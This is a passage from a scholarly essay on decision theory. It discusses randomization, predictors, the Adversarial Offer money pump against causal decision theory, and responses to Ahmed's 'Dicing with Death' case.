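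These habits also differ from person to person. In *A cognitive fingerprint in human random number generation*, Schulz, Baier and colleagues (2021) collected sequences of digits from 115 people and measured how similar the sequences were. Using 300 digits, their method would rate two sequences from the same person as more alike than two from different people 96.5 percent of the time. The patterns were stable over a week, so a predictor might learn them on one occasion and use them on another.

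Some evidence points the other way. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, players whose opponents had no pattern to exploit came fairly close to random behaviour as a group, apart from a slight preference for rock. That experiment looked only for favourite moves and reactions to winning, losing or drawing, so it could have missed subtler patterns. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* also cites research in which people needed tens of rounds to gain a visible advantage over computer opponents with regular habits. The man in Damascus chooses only once, so Death would need to have learned his habits somewhere else.

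The players in these experiments had to randomize in their heads, without a device. The results are a good reason to carry a die, but they do not measure how well anyone could predict whether a player with a die would roll it.

### Situations without a usable device

In the 2021 discussion of Oesterheld and Conitzer's argument, someone asked how often a person really lacks a randomizing device, given that any phone can produce pseudo-random numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it happens every day, and listed four situations:

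- She has to decide too quickly to toss a coin.
- Someone is watching and will treat her differently if she decides by chance.
- Her decision is logically linked to someone else's, and randomizing would break the link.
- Her opponent is clever enough to predict the coin or the random number generator.

Two people's decisions are linked if they reason in exactly the same way, because they will then make the same choice. This can be valuable when both need to cooperate, but if each tosses her own fair coin, their choices match only half the time. The coin still works in this case, as it does when someone is watching, but using it has a drawback, whereas the clever opponent stops the device itself from working.

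Kokotajlo admitted that such situations rarely arise for important decisions, but he still thought that doing better in an unusual class of cases counts in a theory's favour. Oesterheld agreed, and added that humans are normally unable to randomize.

### The claim that a rational agent can always hide it

A ratificationist may answer that actual people have these limitations but an ideally rational agent would not. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this reply for their example of a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer may take one or neither, and the seller puts $3 in each box that she predicts he will not take. In one variant, she leaves both boxes empty if she predicts that his choice will depend on a randomizing device.

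The buyer then has no ratifiable option. If he is sure he will buy one box, he would rather buy the other, and if he is sure he will buy neither, he would rather buy one. If he is sure he will let a device decide whether to buy or which box to buy, he believes that both boxes are empty and would rather keep his dollar. The ratificationist can restore a ratifiable option by insisting that he can randomize without the seller being able to predict it. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that one might then just as well claim that Newcomb-type problems are impossible or irrelevant.

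Strictly speaking, the ability to predict pure acts without error does not imply the ability to detect randomizing. A predictor who sees a single trial choice can have the first ability, yet he cannot tell a buyer who will toss a coin from one who has made up his mind.

But the single sample hides the coin because the predictor is limited, and the ratificationist needs the agent to be able to hide it from every predictor. An agent who could do that could hide any other choice as well. Suppose the buyer could always keep the seller from foreseeing whether he will consult a device. He could then take the first box if he decides to consult it and the second if he decides not to. The seller could not foresee which box he would take, so the buyer would no longer need the device.

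Oesterheld and Conitzer are therefore right about hostile predictors such as Death and the seller, because nobody with this power would have to fear them. Their conclusion is too strong for Newcomb's problem, where someone who means to take one box gains by being predictable and so has no wish to hide her choice. A predictor could still read her, even if he could not read people who wanted to keep their choice secret.

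The ratificationist could retreat to the claim that the buyer can hide his use of a coin from this particular seller. That might be true if, for instance, she had seen him make only one choice. But then whether he could get any advice from ratificationism would depend on how much she happened to know.

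## Whether a causal decision theorist with a coin can still be made to lose money

The seller with two boxes comes from an argument against CDT. In Newcomb's problem, followers of CDT at least leave with $1,000. Oesterheld and Conitzer wanted a case in which a follower of CDT chooses to lose money when he could walk away losing nothing. Such a case matters more in practice than Newcomb's problem because whoever collects the money has a motive to set it up.

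### The Adversarial Offer

The buyer may buy one of the two boxes for $1, or buy neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, so both boxes contain $3 if she predicted he would buy neither. They both believe her predictions are 75 percent accurate. For now, the buyer has no randomizing device.

A box that he buys holds $3 only if she failed to foresee the purchase, which happens 25 percent of the time. On average he therefore gets

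0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

Declining costs nothing, so EDT recommends declining.

CDT instead uses the probabilities he has before he chooses. Let p₁ be his probability that she predicted he would buy the first box, p₂ that she predicted the second, and p₀ that she predicted neither. Then

P(money in the first box) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in the second box) = p₀ + p₁

These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be 1/2 or more. Buying that box has a causal expected value of at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends that he buy it.

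This happens even though he knows all the rules. Once he has paid, he takes his purchase as evidence that she predicted it, and he agrees with her that the box is worth only 75 cents. He can also foresee this regret, like the man in Damascus. The seller doesn't need to know more than he does, because an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside.

In a two-day version, the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A buyer who expects to follow CDT on Tuesday expects to lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the fee. He could instead refuse both offers and lose nothing.

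### How little accuracy the seller needs

Suppose the seller is right with probability 1/2 + ε about which box he will buy, and let M be the prize she puts in the other box. CDT is sure to recommend buying if M/2 is more than the $1 price, and she profits if (1/2 − ε) × M is less than $1. Both conditions hold when

$2 < M < $2 / (1 − 2ε)

Such a prize always exists if ε is above 0. With 55 percent accuracy, she can offer any prize between $2 and about $2.22. At $2.10, one of the boxes looks worth at least 5 cents more than its price, but the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average.

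Someone in an online discussion of the paper suggested a more familiar version, a bet on rock-paper-scissors that pays $6 for a win and costs $5 for a loss. Whatever the opponent plays, one move wins, one loses and one draws, so the expected values of the three moves add up to $1. At least one move must therefore look worth 33 cents or more to a causal decision theorist, who accepts the bet. But if the opponent wins 55 percent of the rounds that are not draws, the player loses an average of 5 cents on each of those rounds.

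Stuart Armstrong independently devised a similar game that can go on forever. In each round, the player says "zero" or "one", or leaves. If a predictor called Omega foresees his answer, he loses 1 unit and plays again. If Omega is wrong, he wins 3 units and the game ends. Whatever he thinks Omega has predicted, he must give at least one answer an even chance or better of differing from the prediction, so a causal decision theorist values that answer at no less than 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Against a perfect predictor, he keeps playing and losing. If Omega is right 90 percent of the time, he can expect nine losses before his win, for a total of −6.

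*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes such a game as a money pump, a way of repeatedly taking money from someone. The player keeps playing despite his losses because, whatever he believes about the next prediction, he calculates that he should play. This is true even if he accepts that Omega predicts everyone else perfectly. One reader of Armstrong's game objected that a player who kept losing would suspect Omega of changing the result after hearing his answer. Under CDT, he would then leave, because he would think his answers were causing his losses. But Omega doesn't cheat in this game, so he would be making the right choice because of a false belief.

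### What a coin changes

A participant in the online discussion who teaches game theory said he would toss a fair coin to decide which box to buy. If the seller cannot predict the toss, the box he buys holds $3 at least half the time, and he gains an average of $0.50 or more instead of losing $0.25. A coin also helps the player in Armstrong's game, who can then expect one loss before his win and a total of 2 units.

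CDT does not require either of them to toss the coin. By the averaging argument, a free toss is never worth more than the better box, so CDT allows the buyer to toss only if the boxes are equally good. Even then, it also allows him to choose a box predictably, and a seller who predicts his choice will have left that box empty.

A seller can also try to prevent ties by always putting an extra $0.01 in the first box. If the buyer thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the $3, CDT now requires him to take the first. The boxes tie only if the probability he gives to the $3 being in the second box exceeds the probability he gives to its being in the first by exactly 1/300, and nothing in CDT gives him that belief.

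Ratificationism does. If he uses a device to buy the first box with a probability of about 0.5017, and the seller's predictions follow the same probabilities, the $3 is more likely to be in the second box by just enough to offset the extra cent. Harper made the same kind of adjustment when he gave the man in Damascus a reason to visit his mother.

Oesterheld acknowledged in an online reply that a follower of CDT could use this idea as a rule, breaking ties with ratifiable odds. If the buyer follows this rule and their beliefs produce a tie, the seller can't reliably take their money with the original offer. So CDT permits the loss when the buyer has a coin, but does not always require it.

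### A seller who leaves both boxes empty

To deal with such buyers, Oesterheld and Conitzer use the seller who leaves both boxes empty if she predicts a toss. Suppose she is also 75 percent accurate at predicting tosses. The table gives the value of each option, minus the price of the box, for a buyer who is sure what he will do.

| If he is sure he will | The first box is worth | The second box is worth | Declining is worth |
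|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the first box | −$0.25 or less | $1.25 or more | $0 |
| Buy the second box | $1.25 or more | −$0.25 or less | $0 |
| Decline | $1.25 or more | $1.25 or more | $0 |
| Toss a fair coin, with the original seller | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Toss a fair coin, with the new seller | −$0.25 or less | −$0.25 or less | $0 |

The fourth row assumes that the original seller expects a coin-tosser to buy one box or the other, with equal probability. Tossing is then ratifiable, because buying either box or declining would be worth no more than the $0.50 the buyer expects from the toss. With the new seller, the buyer would rather decline than toss, so he has no ratifiable option. Changing the odds or using the device to choose between buying and declining doesn't help, because the seller responds in the same way. For randomizing to help, the buyer would have to hide it from the seller.

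Causal decision theorists may do better against this seller, at least at first. The argument that they will always buy relied on at least one box holding money, but this seller may leave both empty. If the buyer is 80 percent sure that the seller predicted a coin toss, each box has at most a 20 percent chance of holding $3 and is worth at most $0.60 to him, so he keeps his dollar.

More generally, let t be his probability that she predicted a toss. The chance that the more promising box holds money is between (1 − t)/2 and 1 − t. Under CDT, he therefore declines whenever t is above 2/3 and buys whenever t is below 1/3. For values in between, his choice depends on how he divides the remaining probability among her other possible predictions.

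Declining keeps the buyer safe only if he acts on the beliefs he held before he reached his decision. A reliable seller would have foreseen that he would decline and would have put $3 in both boxes. If the buyer updates his beliefs once he has decided to decline, then under CDT he should buy a box after all.

### Two ways to restore the loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer offer two schemes for taking money from buyers who would escape in this way. In the simpler one, the seller predicts which box the buyer will choose and fills the boxes as in the original offer, but she removes all the money if she sees him use a coin to choose. CDT counts this loss against tossing the coin because the toss causes it. If she always notices, a toss between the boxes is worth −$1. One of the boxes still looks worth at least $0.50 if he buys it without tossing, so he buys it and loses $0.25 on average.

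The seller doesn't need to be a very good observer. Even a free coin toss is at best as good as choosing the better box, so CDT forbids tossing if there is even a slight risk that she will notice and remove the money. That risk may be too small to matter to a buyer who wants to avoid being predicted.

The seller might see the buyer take out a coin or, more fancifully, detect the brain activity of someone thinking "eeny, meeny, miny, moe". Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to regard this as less realistic than predicting a choice, but it does require different abilities. She made her prediction yesterday, whereas to detect randomizing she would have to watch him until he paid, in case he tossed a coin overnight or let the colour of a passing car decide for him. The scheme also shows less about prediction than it may seem to, because it relies on her seeing that he has consulted a coin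 and would work even if nobody could foresee that he would.

The other scheme does rely on foresight. The seller leaves both boxes empty if she predicts a toss, but raises the prize to offset the buyer's suspicion that they are empty. If he is 80 percent sure that she predicted a toss, the more promising box still has at least a 10 percent chance of holding the prize. With a prize of $15, that box is worth at least $1.50, so according to CDT he should pay $1 for it.

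But a mistake now costs the seller much more. She collects $1 from each sale, so she profits only if the box he buys holds the $15 in fewer than 1 in 15 sales. If it held the prize a quarter of the time, as in the original offer, she would lose an average of $2.75 per sale. To be sure of a sale, she must offer a prize of more than $2/(1 − t), so the box he buys must hold the prize in less than (1 − t)/2 of sales for her to profit. That limit is 10 percent when t is 0.8 and 0.5 percent when t is 0.99.

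Accuracy slightly above chance is therefore enough for the original scheme but not for this one. The seller must also know how suspicious the buyer is. But a buyer who understands himself has less reason to be suspicious. If he knows that CDT will lead him to buy a box outright, and that she is reliable, he should not be 80 percent sure that she predicted a toss. As his suspicion falls, she can offer a smaller prize and make more mistakes and still profit.

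### Whether followers of CDT are already unpredictable

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that CDT tells the buyer to take a box. He thinks the relevant beliefs are those the buyer has when choosing. By then, any inclination to buy a particular box will have made that box look worse, and any inclination to decline will have made both boxes look better. The buyer should therefore remain undecided. If the seller cannot predict how the buyer's indecision will end, it works like a coin and the buyer makes a profit, while followers of EDT decline and get nothing.

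If the buyer can foresee how her deliberation will end, no choice and no state of indecision is stable. Schwarz says that declining still seems better than buying, but he could also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. His reply does not remove the threat from a seller who leaves both boxes empty for anyone she expects to choose at random. If the seller treats indecision like a coin toss, an undecided buyer should expect empty boxes and begin to favour declining. But that gives the buyer a reason to expect full boxes.

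In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) uses a similar idea to argue that some of these problems could not arise. His main example is Arif Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, in which a participant takes one box or two, then bets on whether the predictor foresaw this choice. If the participant uses CDT to compare complete plans for both steps, deciding to take one box makes a plan to take two look better, and vice versa.

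Neal imagines that the participant has a button that switches his choice between one box and two. The participant knows that time will run out within a few minutes, but not exactly when, and his selection at that moment is final. Since each choice makes the other look better, he keeps pressing the button. In Ahmed's version, he ends up with each choice about half the time. Which one he gets depends on exactly when he presses the button, and thoughts of dinner or an uncomfortable chair could change that timing. Neal concludes that a predictor could not be even 80 percent accurate without simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. He adds that if using CDT amounts to randomizing, a problem that forbids randomizing also forbids using CDT, and so cannot test CDT.

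Neal says it would be interesting to find out whether this argument extends to the Adversarial Offer, but does not claim that it does. It seems to extend part of the way. A buyer who kept switching between the boxes until time ran out might be as hard to predict as one who tossed a coin. But the seller in the original offer doesn't need 80 percent accuracy. If the buyer unknowingly lingered slightly longer on one box, the seller could profit with 51 percent accuracy by offering a prize just above $2. And a buyer who acted on his first calculation would never start switching.

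The seller might also predict the switching. Neal quotes the philosophers Spencer and Wells, who suppose in a 2019 paper on a related problem that a predictor may detect mixed strategies and punish them severely. If following CDT leads to random choices, such a predictor could identify whom to punish just by learning who follows CDT. This is close to punishing people for the theory they follow, except that a buyer can avoid any loss by declining to buy.

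### A buyer who may be in a simulation

If the seller does simulate the buyer's thoughts, the buyer may be unable to tell whether he is real or simulated, which would change what his choice can cause. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) begins with Newcomb's problem. An agent who thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated has a causal reason to take one box, because one-boxing in the simulation puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. CDT then values one-boxing at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing.

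The same reasoning applies to the Adversarial Offer. Suppose the seller simulates the buyer once, and the buyer and his simulated self choose independently using the same policy. The most profitable policy is to buy each box a third of the time and decline a third of the time. Each box then holds $3 with probability 2/3, so a purchase gains $1 on average, and the policy earns about $0.67 per offer. A buyer who knows he is real would not ratify this policy, because he would rather always buy.

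A causal decision theorist who might be simulated can accept this policy. If he is real, buying a box gains him $1 on average. If he is simulated, buying a box leaves it empty for his real self, who would have bought that box a third of the time. This costs his real self 1/3 × $3 = $1 on average. If he is equally likely to be real or simulated, the gain and the cost cancel out, so CDT is indifferent between buying and declining and permits the policy.

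Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT permits whatever policy an agent would have thought best in advance, provided she has suitable beliefs about which instance of herself she might be. The proof requires the predictor's response to change smoothly with the agent's odds, which excludes a seller who leaves both boxes empty if the buyer randomizes at all. It also requires the real and simulated buyers to randomize independently. If they shared the result of one coin toss, they would select the same box, and the seller would always have left it empty. Declining would then be the best policy, but CDT would still favour buying a box. A buyer who was sure that she would decline would expect to gain $2 by buying if she was real, and to do no harm by buying if she was simulated, since her real self would decline anyway.

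### Whether the loss counts against CDT

A defender of CDT may accept that a seller could do all this but say that it has no bearing on the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare this reply to saying that a car shouldn't be judged by how it runs under water. They point out that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages. They also want a theory that can guide predictable agents, such as computer programs. If CDT applied only to unpredictable agents, no deterministic program could follow it when a seller had the source code.

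Another reply is that a theory can give good advice and still lose money. Weatherson argues that for almost any two theories, each does worse on average than the other in some cases. But even the less successful policy in his game with the hidden coin earns 42 units, while the buyer in the Adversarial Offer would be better off never meeting the seller.

Followers of EDT can also accept losing bets. In 2015 Conitzer himself published a Dutch book against EDT, meaning a set of bets that its followers accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. It uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes up without knowing whether she has been woken before. So showing that someone can extract money from followers of CDT does not by itself favour EDT. But causal decision theorists can't easily dismiss all such arguments. CDT is a way of maximizing expected utility, and Oesterheld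 and Conitzer observe that some of the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility are Dutch books.

Schwarz is more troubled by a case that J. Dmitri Gallow published in 2021. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one, with A following C. A predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. That box holds nothing, the next one holds $100, and the one after that holds a debt of $100. Suppose the agent takes A. If he swaps it for B, he can be confident that A held the debt and B held nothing, so the swap made him $40 better off. If he keeps A, he can be confident that it holds nothing and B holds $100, so a swap would also have made him $40 better off. Under CDT he should swap in either case, and he ends up $60 poorer. A follower of EDT keeps the first box and breaks even.

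Schwarz thinks the set-up favours followers of EDT, much as Newcomb's problem does. The predictor puts a debt in the first box that a follower of CDT takes, but nothing in the first box that a follower of EDT takes. A die could help here too. If a follower of CDT used one to choose his first box and the predictor could not foresee the result, he would have no reason to think the next box was better than his own, so by CDT he should keep his $60. But CDT permits him to use the die without requiring it, because the three boxes look equally good at the start.

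### Replacing one probability with several

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, but they also describe a modification that might save the theory's main principle. The buyer may have no good reason to settle on a single probability for each box. He could instead follow the maxmin rule, considering several assignments of probabilities and judging each option by the one that is worst for it.

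Suppose he considers every probability from 0.25 to 0.75 for the $3 being in the first box, and assumes it is otherwise in the second. The worst probability for either box is 0.25, which gives buying it an expected value of −$0.25. He therefore declines to buy either, as EDT recommends. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so pays $1,000 more whatever probability he uses.

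Unlike ordinary CDT, this version can give him a reason to toss a coin. A fair coin selects the box with the money half the time, whatever the probability that the money is in the first box. The worst value of tossing is therefore $0.50, which is better than declining and than the worst value of either box. If he faces the seller who empties the boxes for coin-tossers, he should also consider a high probability that both are empty. The worst value of tossing is then negative, so he keeps his dollar.

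This rule makes the buyer refuse bets that many people think he should accept. One of the boxes is sure to contain $3, and some philosophers think a rational agent must accept at least one of two such complementary bets. Seamus Bradley, a philosopher who defends the use of several probabilities, disagrees. The buyer would be just as cautious if nobody had tried to predict him. If a stranger put $3 in one of two boxes on a whim, and the buyer considered the same range of probabilities and had no coin, he would still refuse to pay $1 for either box.

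## Whether to pay for a coin that Death cannot foresee

A seller who empties her boxes gives a causal decision theorist a reason not to use his coin. But CDT can also recommend refusing a coin that costs something, even if nobody will punish him for using it. "Dicing with Death" (2014), by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, uses such a case to argue that CDT is false.

### The merchant's offer

The man in Damascus must again choose between staying and going to Aleppo, and Death has already chosen a city based on a reliable prediction. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) retells the case with a merchant who offers, for a small fee, to toss a fair coin that decides where the man goes. Death can foresee whether the man will accept but not how the coin will land, and he does not punish people for accepting. A man who accepts therefore survives half the time, even though his decision to accept is predictable.

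Let survival be worth 100, death 0 and the fee 1, and let p be the man's credence (his degree of belief) that Death is in Aleppo. CDT then values the options as follows:

- Staying: 100p
- Going: 100(1 − p)
- Tossing: 0.5 × 100 − 1 = 49

The values of the two cities add to 100, so one of them is always worth at least 50. The toss beats staying only if p is below 0.49, and then going is worth more than 51. Under CDT, the man therefore never buys the toss, whatever he believes about Death.

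If Death is right 99 percent of the time about people who choose a city outright, then according to EDT each city is worth 1 and the toss is worth 49, and the man should pay any fee below 49. The table shows what each option is worth to a man who is sure what he will do, assuming that if Death foresees a toss, he is equally likely to be in either city.

| If he is sure he will | Staying is worth | Going is worth | Tossing is worth |
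|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 99 | 49 |
| Go | 99 | 1 | 49 |
| Pay for the toss | 50 | 50 | 49 |

In every row, some city beats the toss, but the toss has the highest value on the diagonal, and those are the values EDT uses to rank the options. The toss isn't ratifiable either because, as Richter saw, randomizing can't be ratifiable if it costs anything.

Lu breaks Ahmed's argument into three premises: CDT does not recommend the toss, the toss is the only rational choice, and a theory that fails to recommend the only rational choice here cannot be correct. Lu accepts the first and doubts the other two. The second is supported by the fact that people who choose a city almost always die, people who pay for the coin survive half the time, and the man knows this. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, use a version in which life is worth $1,000 and the coin costs $1,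 so under CDT one city is always worth at least $500 and the toss is worth $499. They find it hard to believe that even a committed causal decision theorist would refuse the coin if he really met Death.

The usual causalist reply to such a record is weaker here than in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers get rich because they find a full box, which two-boxers never had the chance to take. In Damascus, everyone has the same choice of a safe city, a fatal city, or a coin that gives even odds, so those who buy the coin do not start with better options. Lu also points out that two-boxing is better whatever the agent believes about the box, whereas where the man should go according to CDT depends on where he thinks Death is.

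### Raising the price

Schwarz defends CDT in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He argues that once the man is fairly sure he will toss the coin, Death's location has nothing to do with where the coin will send him. Going straight to Aleppo then offers the same even chance of survival and saves the fee.

This may seem minor when the fee is 1, so Schwarz considers a case where the man must give up his arms to toss the coin. Suppose his arms are worth 40 to him. The toss is then worth 10, which is still more than 1, so under EDT he should give them up. But if he is confident that he will do so, he should also think that leaving for Aleppo at once is worth 50, and leaving would let him keep his arms.

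This makes buying the coin look much less sensible, but it doesn't make going to Aleppo a good plan. If a man follows this reasoning and skips the toss, he has decided on Aleppo, and Death is good at foreseeing such decisions. Schwarz admits that going straight to either city would be even worse than tossing. He suggests that people favour the coin because they assume that one of the options must be rational and can see that going straight to either city isn't. If no option is rational, the objections to going straight to either city don't justify buying the coin.

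However, the options do not all fail by the same amount. At the original fee, a man who is sure he will toss the coin expects to gain 1 by switching to a city, while a man who is sure he will go to a particular city expects to gain 98 by switching to the other.

### Deliberation that ends in divided credence

Joyce's defence concerns the beliefs from which the man should choose. The man's own leanings are evidence about Death, and he gets this evidence free as he deliberates, so he should take it into account before he acts. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, describes the process in four steps:

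1. Work out the expected value of each option from one's current credences.
2. Become more confident of choosing the option that looks best, and less confident of choosing the others.
3. Revise one's credences about the world to fit.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose Death never errs about people who choose a city, and the man begins 90 percent confident that he will stay and 10 percent confident that he will go. His credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.1, so staying is worth 10, going 90 and tossing 49. He sees that going looks best and, since he thinks of himself as rational, becomes more confident that he will go. When he is 30 percent confident that he will go, staying is worth 30 and going 70. At 50 percent, both are worth 50, and he has no reason to revise his credences further.

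If the man becomes certain in one step that he will choose whichever option currently looks better, he will switch back and forth forever. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that smaller swings may still occur along the way, but that the man's credences settle if his adjustments shrink over time. At the end of the process, the toss is not among the options he still thinks he might choose, because those options must be equally good by then and the toss is always worth less than the better city.

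Causal decision theorists disagree about what he should do at this point, though none of the three discussed here tells him to pay the merchant. Harper says he should carry out the matching mixed act. Joyce says he may pick either city for no reason and accept that he will regret it. Soares and Levinstein report a third view, from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, that CDT settles only what the man should believe, not what he should do.

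Soares and Levinstein object that Joyce's permission has odd results when the cities differ slightly. If life is worth $1,000 and the journey to Aleppo costs $1, the man's credences settle at 50.05 percent for staying and 49.95 percent for going. Joyce then allows him to pay a dollar to go to Aleppo, where he knows he will die.

### Why divided credence is not a coin toss

When the man finishes deliberating, he thinks he is equally likely to go to either city and therefore has an even chance of surviving. But a credence of 0.5 only describes his own uncertainty about what he will do. Something still has to break the tie, such as a habit of preferring the nearer city, and if Death knows about the habit, the man's uncertainty will not protect him. The merchant's coin is different because Death is as uncertain as the man about how it will land.

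The difference matters if someone offers the man a bet. While he is undecided, he thinks his odds of surviving are even, so a ticket that pays $11 if he survives is worth $5.50 to him and he would buy it for $1. But if Death always foresees where he will end up, the ticket never pays.

Schwarz therefore separates four cases, according to what Death can foresee. With survival worth 100 and a fee of 1, the average results are:

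| Death can foresee | Follower of CDT who stays undecided until the tie breaks | Follower of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 50 | 49 |
| Only the coin | 50 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 49 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

CDT does better in the first two cases, though a follower of EDT would make herself undecided instead of paying if she could do so at will and knew that it hid her from Death. Ahmed's argument depends on the third case, which Soares and Levinstein build into their version by stipulating that Death perfectly predicts anyone who does not buy the coin.

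Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision in that case, because no choice and no state of indecision is stable. A man who knows that Death can foresee how his indecision will end expects to die if he remains undecided, so going to either city or tossing the coin looks better to him than staying undecided. But if he becomes sure that he will go to one city, the other looks better, and if he becomes sure that he will toss the coin, choosing either city without the toss looks better.

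He finds this awkward, and considers either saying that decision theory gives no answer here or adding a rule for choosing among unstable states. One such rule would rank each state by the expected value the man would assign to it while in it. Under this rule, deciding to toss ranks first, with a value of 49. A causal decision theorist could use the rule to justify buying the coin, but he would then be relying on EDT's ranking of the options whenever his own theory gave no answer.

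In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) criticizes another proposed solution, in which deliberation ends in a "mixed" decision. Plommer argues that in many cases this solution depends on calculating expected utility incorrectly, and tentatively prefers Joyce's account.

### Whether Death could be such a predictor

Lu thinks the third case may not be a coherent decision problem. If the man himself cannot know how his deliberation will end, it is hard to see how Death could have known it in advance, and the man needs some explanation before he can reasonably believe he is in this situation.

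Death might predict the man's choice by extrapolating from his past. Lu replies that the past contains nothing comparable. If the man had met Death like this before, he would probably have died, and if he had survived many such meetings, he should doubt Death's skill. Death might instead simulate the man's reasoning. Lu replies that the simulation would reach the same tie and stop there, because CDT gives no reason to prefer either city.

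Neither reply is conclusive. Death might have learned how the man breaks ties in other matters, such as which of two identical loaves he takes. And a simulation stops at the tie only if it leaves out whatever breaks the tie. If it included the man's habits and the state of his nerves, it would choose the same city as he does, even if he doesn't know what breaks the tie, unless a real chance event decided the matter. Lu makes a stronger point in saying that Ahmed's story is incomplete without some such explanation.

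Lu also objects that the man would be foolish to pay for a chance device if he can turn himself into one by thinking, and that he could always toss the penny the merchant wants as a fee. This is a good reason to refuse the merchant if Death cannot foresee how the penny will land. But CDT at most permits the man to toss the penny, and it forbids randomizing if he has to pay the merchant's fee to do it.

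To explain why the coin seems attractive, Lu compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99 percent of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of his kick by sending a shock to his brain, but it leaves a small scar on his hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches the kicker's muscles and face until the last moment. Using the gadget deprives the goalkeeper of information and raises the chance of a goal to one half, so CDT recommends it. In the second case, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks the gadget would then leave the kicker with a scar and no benefit. He thinks people want to buy the coin because they confuse Death with the first goalkeeper, when Death is like the second.

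The comparison isolates the disputed question of whether it matters that the prediction has already been made, but it will not persuade someone who sides with Ahmed. If the second goalkeeper still saves 99 percent of ordinary kicks, players who use the gadget score half the time and the others score once in a hundred kicks. Someone who would buy the coin can accept the scar for the same reason.

Lu concedes that refusing the coin is highly counterintuitive, and that followers of CDT do badly if Ahmed's case is possible and they cannot randomize for free. Lu ultimately answers that the man was unlucky to meet Death, and that a theory of rational choice can only help him make the best of the situation.

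### Risk and the coin

Someone might want to buy the coin because they dislike risk, which ordinary expected utility theory leaves out. Solomon finds that this explanation works for a similar case but not for Ahmed's.

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells describe a similar case, in which an agent can take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes. If the predictor foresaw that she would take one box, he put $100 in the other. If he foresaw that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. At least one box always has an expected value of $50 or more, so an agent who follows CDT never takes the envelope, just as she never buys the toss for 49. Joyce has called the two cases equivalent.

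Solomon disagrees, because the envelope is safe and the coin is not. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that starts from an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. Suppose the function squares the probability. An agent who is 50 percent confident that the predictor foresaw the envelope, and 25 percent confident of each box, then values each box at

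50 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = $31.25

She therefore takes the envelope. A man with the same attitude to risk who thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city values each city at 100 × 0.5² = 25. A free toss is also worth 25, and one that costs 1 is worth 24. Risk aversion gives him no reason to buy the coin, because a toss can send him to his death just as choosing either city can.

Solomon sees a difference in the kind of probability each option involves. If the man goes to Aleppo, his objective chance of dying is already 1 or 0, depending on where Death is, and his credence of 0.5 averages over these two possibilities. If he tosses the coin, his chance of dying is 0.5 wherever Death is. So tossing lowers his chance of dying by 0.5 if Death is in the city he would have chosen, and raises it by 0.5 otherwise. Solomon finds it plausible that the man should be indifferent between tossing and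 choosing a city himself.

This symmetry holds only if the man thinks the two possibilities equally likely. If he judges by what happened to others who chose a city outright, he should be almost certain that his chance of dying is 1, and the toss would be a clear improvement. He might also distrust any single credence about where Death is and follow the maxmin rule. If he considers every probability from 0.25 to 0.75 that Death is in Aleppo, the worst value of each city is 25, while the toss is worth 49 at every probability in that range. Maxmin favors paying for the coin because the rule penalizes uncertainty about the right probability, which the coin removes, rather than risk itself.

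Solomon's version of the case has no fee, and Death cannot foresee even that the man will use the coin. This makes little difference to the dispute, since Ahmed's Death does nothing about a toss that he foresees.

### What functional decision theory recommends

Soares and Levinstein use the case to argue for FDT, on which an agent should choose as if she were deciding what her decision procedure does wherever it operates. They think CDT goes wrong by holding Death's location fixed while varying the man's choice. Under FDT, whichever city the man's procedure selected, Death would have foreseen this and gone there too, so each city is worth about 0. If the procedure selects the coin, Death foresees the purchase but not the result, so the toss is worth 49 and the man should pay.

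EDT gives the same advice, but Soares and Levinstein say it does so for the wrong reason, because it counts every correlation between an act and the world. In their example, a woman hears a rumour that termites have infested her house, which would cost her $1,000,000. She then receives a demand for $1,000 from an honest and accurate predictor who knows whether the rumour is true. He sends it only if the house is free of termites and she will pay, or the house has termites and she will not. If she pays, she can infer that there are no termites, so EDT tells her to pay. But neither paying nor her decision procedure affects whether there are termites, so FDT tells her to keep her money.

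FDT therefore lets an agent buy the coin without also paying for good news. But it needs an account of what would be true if a decision procedure had a different output, even though the procedure is a mathematical function whose output for a given input could not have been different. It also needs an account of how similar a predictor's model must be to count as the same procedure. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that no full theory of either exists.

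### If Death also kills those who toss

So far Death has not interfered with the man's buying a coin. Armendt mentions Weirich's 1985 version, in which Death would know if the man randomized and would abandon his appointments to find him wherever he was. Suppose Death does this whenever he predicts a toss, and the merchant still charges 1.

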